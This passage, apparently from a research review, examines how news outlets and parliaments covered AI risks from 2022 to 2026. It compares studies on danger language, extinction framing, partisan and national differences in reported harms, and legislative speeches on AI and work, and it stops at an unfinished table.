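To find out how much of this coverage dealt with danger, Ryazanov and colleagues selected 19 semantic frames, such as warning, attack, theft, weapon and being at risk. The share of articles with at least one of them, in a sentence that mentioned AI, went from 37.7% to 44.8%. In numbers of articles, that means:

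Before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 a month

After: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 a month

The monthly number of articles with danger language rose about 7.6-fold, mostly because the total number of articles grew. If the share with danger language had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been 317 such articles a month. The higher share added about 60.

Even the rise in the share may overstate how much the language changed. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times afterwards, and the software examined only sentences that mentioned AI, so later articles had more chances to contain a danger frame. A better measure is danger frames as a proportion of all frames the software found, because writing more about AI does not in itself raise it. That proportion rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%, so the language did become more concerned with danger.

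The mix of outlets in the corpus also changed. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles dated from before ChatGPT's launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little on AI until then, while *Forbes* had covered it all along. Some of the shift in language may therefore have come from newsrooms that increased their AI coverage after the launch, rather than from reporters who already covered AI becoming more worried.

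### What the new warnings were about

The "Warning" frame grew most, from 37 occurrences in the first six months to 845 in the second. The software detects it almost entirely from forms of the verb "to warn". Its share tripled after allowing for the larger volume of text. The share of sentences about risky situations, with words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", nearly doubled. The frames for catastrophe, killing and weapons had no statistically significant increase in share.

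Journalists mostly wrote about warnings and risks rather than death and destruction. Frames for people in charge, such as chief executives and ministers, and for quoted statements also became more common. This fits a familiar kind of article that reports what an important person has said about AI without describing any harm in detail.

Two of the researchers' annotators, one trained in computer science and one in the social sciences, then read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. They agreed fairly well on whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it or neither (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for the earlier sentences and 0.64 for the later ones). Each pair of numbers in the table gives the lower and higher of their two counts.

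| What the sentence says about AI | Before launch (of 200) | After launch (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a source of danger (total) | 62–70 | 128–135 |
| Broad or unspecified threat | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| Danger to humanity, extinction | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Crime and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Specific reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| AI helps against a danger | 56–58 | 29–35 |
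| Neutral or unclear | 74–80 | 36–37 |

Before ChatGPT, sentences that mentioned both AI and danger presented AI as the remedy, such as a tool for reducing some other risk, almost as often as they presented it as the threat. Afterwards, they presented it as the threat about four times as often as the remedy. Neutral sentences about military AI, which took no clear position, dropped from 12–14 to 3–4. Weapons had been one of the main themes of AI danger in the mid-2010s, but by early 2023 the popular sites seldom mentioned them in this way.

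Ryazanov and colleagues name two causes of the shift. One is worry about particular uses, above all fraud and abuse, since a chatbot can write convincing scam emails or a pupil's exam answers. The other is talk of "AI risks" without saying what they are. Their annotators' labels suggest that this vague talk contributed more. Broad threats account for 30 of the 58 additional sentences that one annotator labelled as AI danger, and 29 of the other's 73. Crime and cheating account for 8 and 12. Extinction accounts for slightly more, 10 and 14, although the researchers do not single it out as a cause.

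Extinction warnings rose from about 11% of all the sampled sentences to about 17%, though the samples are small enough that chance could explain the change in one annotator's labels, but probably not in the other's. Among sentences that presented AI as a danger, the share about extinction fell from a third to a quarter because vaguer fears grew faster. Danger frames of all kinds became 9.5 times as numerous in half a year, so if the two samples are typical, sentences about extinction became roughly 14 to 16 times as numerous.

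The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, was about 1.9% both before the launch (15 articles) and after it (100 articles). Ryazanov and colleagues had not expected this. It may mean that popular sites reported warnings about the end of humanity without using the vocabulary of the people giving them.

The corpus ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it includes the two months after the pause letter but not the reaction to the statement. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* opens with *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, which carried the words "The End of Humanity" with the letters A and I highlighted. The six-month average also combines December 2022, when most articles were probably about a surprising new chatbot,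 with April and May 2023, when many were about the pause letter or Hinton. Ryazanov and colleagues write that the main trends are almost certainly due to ChatGPT, while acknowledging that their method cannot establish causes. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the volume of coverage, but the open letters and their signatories are partly responsible for the warnings.

### Sweden's opinion pages

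*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a smaller study, separates present dangers from distant ones and also records who was writing. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched a Swedish press archive for opinion articles on AI from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were mainly about AI and the rest mentioned it only in passing. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 among themselves and judged whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete, current problems, such as unreliable facial recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

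| Author's background | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

From January 2023, opinion articles on AI appeared much more often. Articles on short-term risk increased the most, while those on long-term risk rose modestly. Bruinsma and colleagues show this in a graph but do not give the numbers for each period. The whole sample contains only 11 articles on long-term risk, so the rise may amount to a handful of articles. Bruinsma and colleagues also give no measure of agreement between the three coders.

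Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, more than any other group. Politicians wrote fewer than a fifth, and none of theirs was mainly about long-term risk. Three-quarters of the politicians' articles in the table contained no core argument about risk. The researchers had expected academics to lead the debate, but this departs from the usual pattern in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally done much to shape opinion.

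Of the 15 computer scientists in the study, 13 wrote about short-term risk and none about long-term risk. The long-term articles came mainly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote all four articles from that field. Extinction framing in Swedish newspapers therefore depended on very few people, and in so small a sample one frequent contributor can look like a trend.

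The debate could still be sharp. In February 2023 an article in *Göteborgs-Posten* accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the paper published another, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of its writers, Moa Johansson, is also one of the researchers behind the study, so a colleague coded that article.

Opinion pages differ from news because outsiders write most of the articles, and editors choose among them partly to prompt debate. Still, the Swedish results and Ryazanov's both show that talk of present harms grew alongside talk of extinction, and in Sweden it grew faster.

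### Alarm in the headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, looked for alarm in 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The headlines covered the same twelve months that Ryazanov and colleagues studied. Their number rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT to 1,409 in the six months after. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, but the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half.

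Sanguinetti and Palomo thought the labels "positive" and "negative" missed the real problem. They call it AI anxiety, the feeling that AI is an alien thing that nobody made or controls, and they built an index of it from nine features of headlines. A headline scores higher if AI is the subject, if the verb describes something people do, or if it mentions a threat such as machines escaping control or making humans obsolete. It also scores higher for words about the future or uncertainty, for question marks, for addressing the reader directly, and for naming few specific people or places.

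The index rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT's launch. It fell by 6.8% in the national papers but rose by 61.4% in the regional papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo conclude that papers with little previous experience of AI became more anxious when they suddenly had to cover it. *Manchester Evening News* published 27 times as many AI headlines after the launch as before, and *Münchner Merkur* almost 38 times as many.

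Part of the 61% increase in the regional papers' anxiety score reflects a change in which papers were publishing on AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate increases for four of the five regional papers, and these range from 16% to 59%, all below the group's figure. The fifth, *Ouest France*, is unlikely to explain the gap because it published so few articles on AI. Before ChatGPT's launch, *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper that had covered AI steadily and had the lowest anxiety score of the ten papers studied, supplied 79 headlines, while the other regional papers supplied very few. Afterwards the others, including *Manchester Evening News*, which had the highest anxiety score of the ten, published far more.

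The nine features are also only loosely related to one another. The index scored 0.59 on omega, a measure of internal consistency for which a common rule of thumb is at least 0.7. Some of the features, such as question marks and easy words, are as much signs of clickbait as of fearmongering. Most importantly, the index began to fall in both groups of papers in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, just as extinction warnings were becoming more frequent. The index is useful for measuring overexcited headlines, but it does not track extinction framing.

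### Coverage up to 2024

Few studies follow the news beyond ChatGPT's first six months. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, analysed 836 English-language articles from October 2019 to July 2024 and 826 Spanish-language ones from December 2020 to July 2024. They used software to sort each set into 20 topics, then read representative articles and merged the topics into six broader narratives. One of these, "AI versus human", covers both whether machines can match human intelligence and the "risks of extinction". This narrative was about equally prominent in both languages.

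Within that narrative, Paganoni and Becerra found two accounts of how catastrophe might happen. In one, people lose control of AI, and in the other, competition between companies or states disrupts society or escalates into conflict. The warnings often came from leaders of technology companies and celebrities such as Musk and Hawking. The researchers contrast this with earlier news about "big data", in which the usual danger was a company or a government spying on people. They argue that by 2024 newspapers also presented AI as something that could fabricate reality through deepfakes and might even wipe out humanity.

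That contrast is plausible, but their corpus cannot show when it arose or how large it is. They took at most 100 articles from each outlet, and for the Spanish group they used each newspaper's own search ranking, which favoured recent stories. The collection is therefore better suited to close reading than to measuring how common a framing was. The narrative also combines articles about whether a computer can be creative with articles about human extinction, so even its size is a poor guide to how much of it uses the extinction framing.

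For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) collected 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets and scored them with dictionaries of positive and negative words. The average tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year. Over seven years that comes to about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an article from the middle of the 2018 range to around the 42nd percentile. The change is real but small, and a reader would hardly notice it from one year to the next.

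Paluch had predicted that the tone would improve instead. His prediction did hold for words about the future, which he scored separately by subtracting negative expectations from positive ones. Talk of the future became slightly more hopeful, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, mostly because of centrist outlets. American journalists, on average, therefore described AI's future a little more favourably in the same years that extinction warnings spread. Many articles about investment and new products can outweigh a smaller number about catastrophe, so average tone is a poor substitute for counting extinction warnings.

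Paluch also compared the month before the launch of ChatGPT with the month after, and found no reliable break in the overall trend of either measure. The comparison ends on 30 December 2022, well before the pause letter, so it covers only the first reaction to the product. Only the launch of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in May 2020 coincided with a clear drop in tone. Hardly anyone outside technical circles noticed that launch at the time, so the pandemic and the other grim news of that summer are at least as likely to have caused the drop.

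His search kept only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", a weakness he points out himself. By 2023 a reporter could easily write about "AI" or "ChatGPT" without using that phrase, and if the articles the search missed were more negative or more positive than the rest, the trend in the thesis is wrong to that extent.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the largest corpus, with 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million Twitter posts from verified accounts. The researchers used software to find clusters of words that occur in similar contexts, and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 about what the clusters meant to them. They labelled one Twitter cluster "Existential Risk", and its leading words include "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in the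 newspapers is "X-risk Campaigns", whose leading words include "doomsday" but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". The old confusion between killer robots and human extinction evidently persisted into the 2020s.

Anthis and colleagues chart how often selected frames came up over time, but only for the Twitter posts, which end in April 2023. They do not give yearly figures for the newspaper articles. The corpus could be used to trace how extinction coverage developed in the year after the 2023 statement, but the published results do not show this.

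### No count of extinction coverage for 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of news articles about extinction, or their share of AI coverage, that runs through 2024, 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is a data series on AI risk coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, which *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses to test whether news about AI risk affects share prices. The share of the newspaper's articles that concerned AI risk rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

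In this series, the longest available, attention to AI risk did not collapse after ChatGPT stopped being a novelty. But the series covers AI risks of every kind, and the newspaper writes for investors, who may care more about a copyright lawsuit or a failed data-centre deal than about human extinction. The percentage is also a share of all the newspaper's articles, not just those about AI, so much of the rise may reflect more coverage of AI, as it did on the popular sites in 2022 and 2023.

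Other studies offer single snapshots. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 7.24% of a worldwide sample of articles, far behind social harms. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* found that coverage of generative AI comes in bursts around product launches and policy debates, so the results of a snapshot depend heavily on its dates. A sample from June 2023 would probably contain many more warnings than one from the previous autumn. Other researchers have read articles closely instead of counting them. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova examined how a selection of British articles presented AI as an existential risk. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports researchers' finding that all three newspapers they studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

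Extinction returned to the headlines in September 2026. A television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried a report by Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which said that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. In *The Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers short of answers. The American journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks on "doomsday gibberish" that the technology industry had fed to it. These examples and impressions show that extinction was in the news, but none of the three writers counted articles, and it remains unknown whether extinction took up more of the coverage in September 2026 than in June 2023.

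## Which risks the press of different countries and political leanings reports

Two studies by the same team show which AI risks the press reported from January 2022 to October 2024, though no yearly count of extinction coverage runs up to 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers English-language news from 27 countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) then compares six of those countries and sorts American outlets by political leaning. Both draw on GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, so many of the same articles probably appear in both.

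### How a language model sorted the risks

The 27-country study searched for 41 terms, including "chatbot", "facial recognition" and "weapons system", and kept only articles from national news outlets that had a rating for political bias. Paywalls and dead links then eliminated almost three-quarters of those, leaving 42,853 articles, 43% of them American. The regional labels are loose because the search was only in English. Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the "European" articles, and Israel supplied 92% of those from the "Middle East".

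OpenAI's model GPT-4o read the articles and wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm they mentioned, finding 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two researchers labelled 1,060 of these sentences by hand and agreed almost perfectly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). They started from a list of risks based on government and company policies, but the list had no category for human extinction, so they added one, along with 15 others. GPT-4o then labelled all the sentences, and the researchers combined the categories into 12 groups.

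They published detailed results only for the six groups in which the model found at least 70% of the harms that the two researchers had assigned to them.

| Group | What it includes | Share of articles that mention a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Jobs and the economy, deception, elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, copyright, crime | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
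| Content safety | Sexual images, hate speech, violence | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six groups by number of articles, but the ranking depends on which groups the researchers dropped. When they counted harms instead of articles and included every group, it ranked ninth of 12. Malfunctions, poor regulation, false information and usability problems all ranked above it.

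The percentages also leave out the articles that mentioned no harm at all, which made up 62% of the sample. Existential risk as a share of the whole sample is:

0.0724 × 16,312 ≈ 1,180 articles

1,180 / 42,853 ≈ 2.8%

Some of the 42,853 articles matched only a term such as "virtual reality", so the share among articles actually about AI may be a little higher. But GPT-4o applied the existential label too often. It found 36 of the 38 harms that the researchers had labelled existential, and also added about 12 that they had put in other categories. The instructions printed in the appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error, so the model probably relied on the category's name.

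### Differences between countries

News media in all six world regions reported societal risks most often, followed by legal risks. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles that reported harms in Europe and the Middle East, the highest share, and in 6.7% in North America. Africa had the lowest share.

For the six-country study, the researchers replaced their own categories with those of the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that merges 56 existing lists of AI risks into seven domains. GPT-4o matched the human labels much better than in the 27-country study, with an average F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.60. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. However, the prompt in the appendix lists the categories of the 27-country study, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the model was told to do.

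| Risk domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
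| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Articles that mention a harm | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every domain except privacy and security. With more than 12,000 articles, though, even small differences pass that test. A standard measure of how strongly two things are related, Cramér's V, runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For socioeconomic harms, where the test statistic χ² was 54.76, it is:

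V = √(χ² / n) = √(54.76 / 12,385) ≈ 0.07

An article's country of origin is a very weak predictor of whether it mentions economic harm. Most of the difference between countries comes from India and Israel, where outlets covered such harms less often. Allaham and colleagues describe misuse as the most important category in Britain, but only slightly more articles there covered it than covered socioeconomic harms (804 versus 779).

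Researchers suggest that discrimination and toxicity may have ranked higher in South Africa and Israel because of South Africa's post-apartheid debates and the conflicts in the Middle East. But *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the South African articles and *The Jerusalem Post* 71% of the Israeli ones, so a simpler explanation could be the interests of these two newsrooms.

Some countries' newspapers may also be more negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 AI articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary lesson, such as one about risk, privacy or accountability, but the gap fell to 5 points among articles with a similar tone. Among comparison articles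 not mainly about AI, 41% of the North American ones were negative, against 15–25% elsewhere. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

This is plausible, but the researchers' published instructions asked the models how each story portrayed AI, not how negative it was overall. Comparing articles with the same tone towards AI therefore removes much of the attitude the researchers were trying to explain. It is also unclear what the models' answers mean for articles about something other than AI. One of the two Chinese outlets, *China Daily*, is state-run, which may also explain part of the contrast.

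### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues grouped the American outlets by their ratings on Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates the political leaning of news sources. Outlets rated as right-leaning reported discrimination more often than those rated as left-leaning.

| Risk domain | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
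| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-rated and right-rated outlets focused on different victims. Left-rated outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant after a facial-recognition error. Right-rated outlets complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. In Entman's terms these are rival frames with different problems, causes and remedies, but the count groups them under the same label.

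Outlets divided over misuse in the same way. Those on the right worried that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while those on the left worried that others would use it to "push far-right agenda on social media". These phrases probably come from GPT-4o's summaries rather than the articles, so they are weak evidence of the journalists' wording. Such language did reach the public, though, as Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Fox News host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

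Political leaning made more difference to coverage than country did, at least for discrimination and toxicity, but both relationships were weak. Cramér's V is about 0.12 between the American leaning groups and 0.05 between countries.

The right-rated group supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, and almost all came from five websites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. NewsBusters, which exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, supplied 116 of those articles. Fox Business counted as right-centre, along with *Forbes* and *Fortune*, and that group covered socioeconomic harms more than any other (40.2%). More than half of the "least biased" articles came from the financial site Benzinga, and many of the rest from Channel NewsAsia, a Singaporean broadcaster that the researchers listed as American. The results therefore describe these websites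 better than they describe conservative or neutral journalism in general.

Right-rated outlets paid somewhat more attention to extinction. In the 27-country study, 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% for left-rated outlets. In the six-country study, left-rated American outlets tended to discuss AI safety in terms of unreliable chatbots, and right-rated ones in terms of catastrophe or loss of control. The most dramatic figure, 23.1% for right-rated outlets in Australia and New Zealand, is too unreliable to carry weight because it appears to come from only 13 articles. It matches three out of 13, and the 61.5% published for societal risks in the same outlets matches eight out of 13.

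Evidence on the British press is mixed. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Brennen found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins read 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found no difference between left and right in how the headlines warned of danger. Headlines leave much less room for such differences than whole articles do. These findings don't show whether parties in parliament divide in the same way.

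### Where extinction, jobs, bias and weapons end up

Neither set of categories closely matches the competing descriptions of AI's dangers since the mid-2010s. The percentages below are shares of articles that mention a harm. The percentages for the six-country study combine all six countries.

| Danger | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A group of its own (7.2%) | Part of AI system safety, with unreliable and opaque software (19.1%) |
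| Jobs | Part of economic risks, with financial instability (25.3%), inside the societal group | Part of socioeconomic and environmental harms, with inequality, weak regulation and pollution (36.1%) |
| Bias | A category of its own (13.0%), inside the legal group | Part of discrimination and toxicity, with hate speech and other harmful content (20.1%) |
| Weapons | Split between content safety and a group that the researchers dropped | Part of malicious actors and misuse, with fraud and disinformation (33.1%) |
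| Losing a race with China | No category | No category |

The MIT list does include "competitive dynamics", but as the danger that a race leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. Politicians who fear losing the race usually conclude that development should go faster.

The category in the last column accounts for about one article in three, but most of those articles may have been about scams and fake videos rather than autonomous weapons. Neither study gives a separate figure for autonomous weapons. Similarly, the 19.1% for AI system safety covers chatbot mistakes as well as extinction warnings, so the share of articles warning of extinction could be much lower.

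Grouping the harms differently would change the ranking, especially of extinction and bias. Among the 1,060 harms that the researchers labelled by hand, 38 were existential and 37 concerned discrimination, so the two are nearly equal when counted separately. But the legal group combines discrimination with privacy, free expression, intellectual property and crime, for a total of 170, more than four times the existential total. GPT-4o's labels for the whole corpus put discrimination in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Chance could explain some of the difference between the hand labels and GPT-4o's, because the hand-labelled sample is small. The model may also have applied the discrimination label more broadly than people did.

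The evidence on economic harm is stronger. It was the largest single category in the hand-labelled sample, with 140 harms, and the model found it in three and a half times as many articles as existential risk. No reasonable regrouping of the categories would put existential risk ahead of it, although "economic" covers more than lost jobs.

### Does doom dominate AI news?

Few English-language news articles in these years raised the risk of human extinction. It appeared in about one in 14 articles that mentioned a harm, and about one in 36 of all the articles in the sample. Similarly, Vicsek and colleagues found that leading American newspapers focused more on current uses of AI than on speculative futures.

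Headlines help explain the impression of doom. Roe and Perkins put 248 of their 671 British headlines, or 37%, under "impending danger", more than under any other theme. Explanations of what AI is came second, with 26%. But the danger theme combined robots taking people's jobs, Elon Musk's warnings of "annihilation" and unspecified "significant harm", so it measures alarm of every sort. They also collected the headlines while AI coverage was surging, with five times as many in May 2023 as in January.

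The two studies by Allaham and colleagues, by contrast, combine almost three years of coverage into one figure. They show which risks took up the most space over the period, and in which outlets, but not whether coverage of any risk was rising or falling. An average of 7.2% could combine a few weeks in 2023 when extinction was widely covered with many months when it was hardly mentioned. Danger language became more common after ChatGPT's launch, as Ryazanov and colleagues found, but neither Allaham study can date or confirm the change.

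English-language samples may also miss how the press elsewhere covered the subject. The University of Manchester reported that *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* carried comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change between 2020 and 2023. Existential fears therefore reached Dutch and Brazilian readers too, though these examples don't show how often.

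Only a small share of the AI coverage in the 27-country study mentioned existential risk, but that could still amount to many articles. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. If the rest were similar, the outlets published around 130 articles a month that mentioned existential risk, and someone who followed AI news closely could easily have come across such a warning every day.

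## Counting AI in parliaments: how often it is raised and what about

Legislatures raise AI far more often than they did a decade ago, though it still takes up little of their time. The widest count is in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It is based on a search for the phrase "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the published proceedings of legislatures in 75 countries and territories. The phrase came up in 1,557 sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. The 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 total.

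The worldwide series stops there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead counts witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress, who rose in number from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023.

Mentions of AI and machine learning in the records of the US Congress and the British Parliament began rising well before ChatGPT. They rose during the 2010s and were still rising in 2020, when they fell in Canada. The 2019–20 Congress mentioned AI in its bills and reports more than three times as often as the previous Congress. Stanford HAI found 136 mentions of AI in committee reports alone in 2023–24, up from about 74 in the previous two years.

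### What a mention is worth

Stanford's researchers counted each session once, however often AI came up in it. A passing mention of AI in a session on broadband therefore adds as much to the total as a full day's debate on an AI bill. Passing mentions are common. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a study of British debates, describes AI as almost a catchphrase in 2018. One MP that year praised the potential of "machine learning, AI, the internet of things and so on".

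Counting the sessions that mention AI can also hide growth. A parliament that meets 100 times a year can never have a count above 100, whether its members mention AI once per session or fifty times. In countries where AI already comes up at most sessions, the count will level off even if members mention it more often each year.

National totals depend heavily on how each parliament organises and publishes its work. Spain led in 2024 with 314 sessions mentioning AI, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Those three accounted for 31% of the world total, while 18 of the 75 legislatures had no mentions. Spain's figure is higher than the number of working days in a year, so it must include several meetings on the same day, probably of committees. China's National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers could search only the premier's annual report.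 As a result, China's count can hardly exceed one a year, even though it is the world's second AI power.

The search also missed members who said only "AI", "ChatGPT" or "algorithm", a weakness it shares with several of the newspaper studies. The totals are raw counts, with no figure for their share of all proceedings, so they would also rise if parliaments sat longer or put more transcripts online. They combine warnings about the end of civilisation with praise for a hospital's new scanner, without separating the two.

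### A million and a half speeches

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, solve several of these problems for one subject, AI and work. The Amsterdam researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches from the official records of 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. The parliaments include those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. They were chosen because their records identify each speech and speaker, so they are not a random sample of the world's legislatures. The researchers left out procedural remarks and anything said by the chair, and concentrated on full sittings of the lower house.

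They found the relevant speeches in two steps. First, they searched for words for AI, automation and related technologies in each parliament's languages. They kept the word lists broad on purpose, because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but couldn't recover any that the search missed. The search returned 19,411 candidate speeches.

Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each candidate speech, in its original language, by whether it connected AI to work. Direct connections concerned jobs, wages, skills, job quality or control in the workplace, while indirect ones could be broader points about productivity or the capacity of public services. The model kept 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 had a direct connection. That total averages about four speeches a month in each of the 33 parliaments over 40 months.

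The model also labelled whether each speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. There were four possible responses:

- Enablement and investment, such as subsidies for firms, infrastructure or a national AI strategy.
- Regulation and restriction, such as limits on surveillance, a say for workers, a moratorium or a tax on robots.
- Training, including retraining and lifelong learning.
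- Compensation for losses, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income.

A speech could receive up to two responses. Calling for both new safeguards and retraining, for example, would earn it both labels.

Chueri and Törnberg tested the model against 538 speeches labelled by their lead human coder. The model and the coder agreed almost perfectly on whether a speech was about AI and work (Cohen's kappa = 0.95). On the frames, the model's F1 score was 0.89 for threat and opportunity and 0.88 for the responses. A second person then coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult, including borderline cases and rare responses. Kappa for relevance fell to 0.68, which is still reasonable, and the frame scores fell only slightly.

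The frame scores are slightly inflated because they cover only speeches that both the person and the model considered relevant. The tests also provide little information about relevant speeches that were left out of the candidate set because they contained none of the listed words. Still, this validation is far better than that of most of the newspaper studies, and labelling errors of this size can't explain the largest differences between parties.

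### AI and work: three times the share, still under 1%

The word search picked out 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Within those speeches, the part concerned with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all parliamentary speech that dealt with AI and work:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%

The share of speeches about AI and work tripled, from about one in 520 to one in 175, but remained below 1%.

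| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and anything else | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| All AI speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |

Work accounts for three-fifths of the growth in speeches about AI. The share of speeches on all other AI subjects combined, from health to deepfakes to extinction, grew by only about 30%. The total share of speeches about AI rose by just under a fifth a year on average, close to the 21% increase in Stanford's session count in 2024, although the two measure different things in partly different countries.

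The last column covers four months, so a big debate in a few talkative parliaments could shift it. The totals for all AI speech come from the word search alone, so they include some speeches about automation or software that few people would call AI.

Fears of mass unemployment had almost disappeared from leading American newspapers by 2021, whereas parliaments linked AI to work more and more often from 2023 onward. The tripling doesn't measure worry about jobs, because a speech claiming that AI will raise productivity also counts as a speech about work. Chueri and Törnberg's main comparison of threat and opportunity combines all the years, so it doesn't show whether worry grew.

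### Which parties see a threat

For the comparison between parties, Chueri and Törnberg sorted parties into seven families, from the radical left to the radical right. About 86% of the speeches on AI and work came from parties in these families. A simple average could mislead, because one talkative party could stand in for its whole family, or a family could look gloomy only because it is strong in gloomy countries. The researchers therefore used a statistical model with a separate term for each influence:

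log-odds of a frame = overall level + year + party family + country + individual party

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that a speech contains the frame divided by the chance that it doesn't. The party-family term measures how much Green parties, for example, differ from conservative ones when the model's other variables are held constant.

Party families differ sharply in what they say about AI and work, but hardly in how often they talk about it. Liberals do so most, and Greens and the radical left least, but the margins of error overlap.

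| Party family | Speeches that present AI as a threat to work | Speeches that present it as an opportunity | Most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
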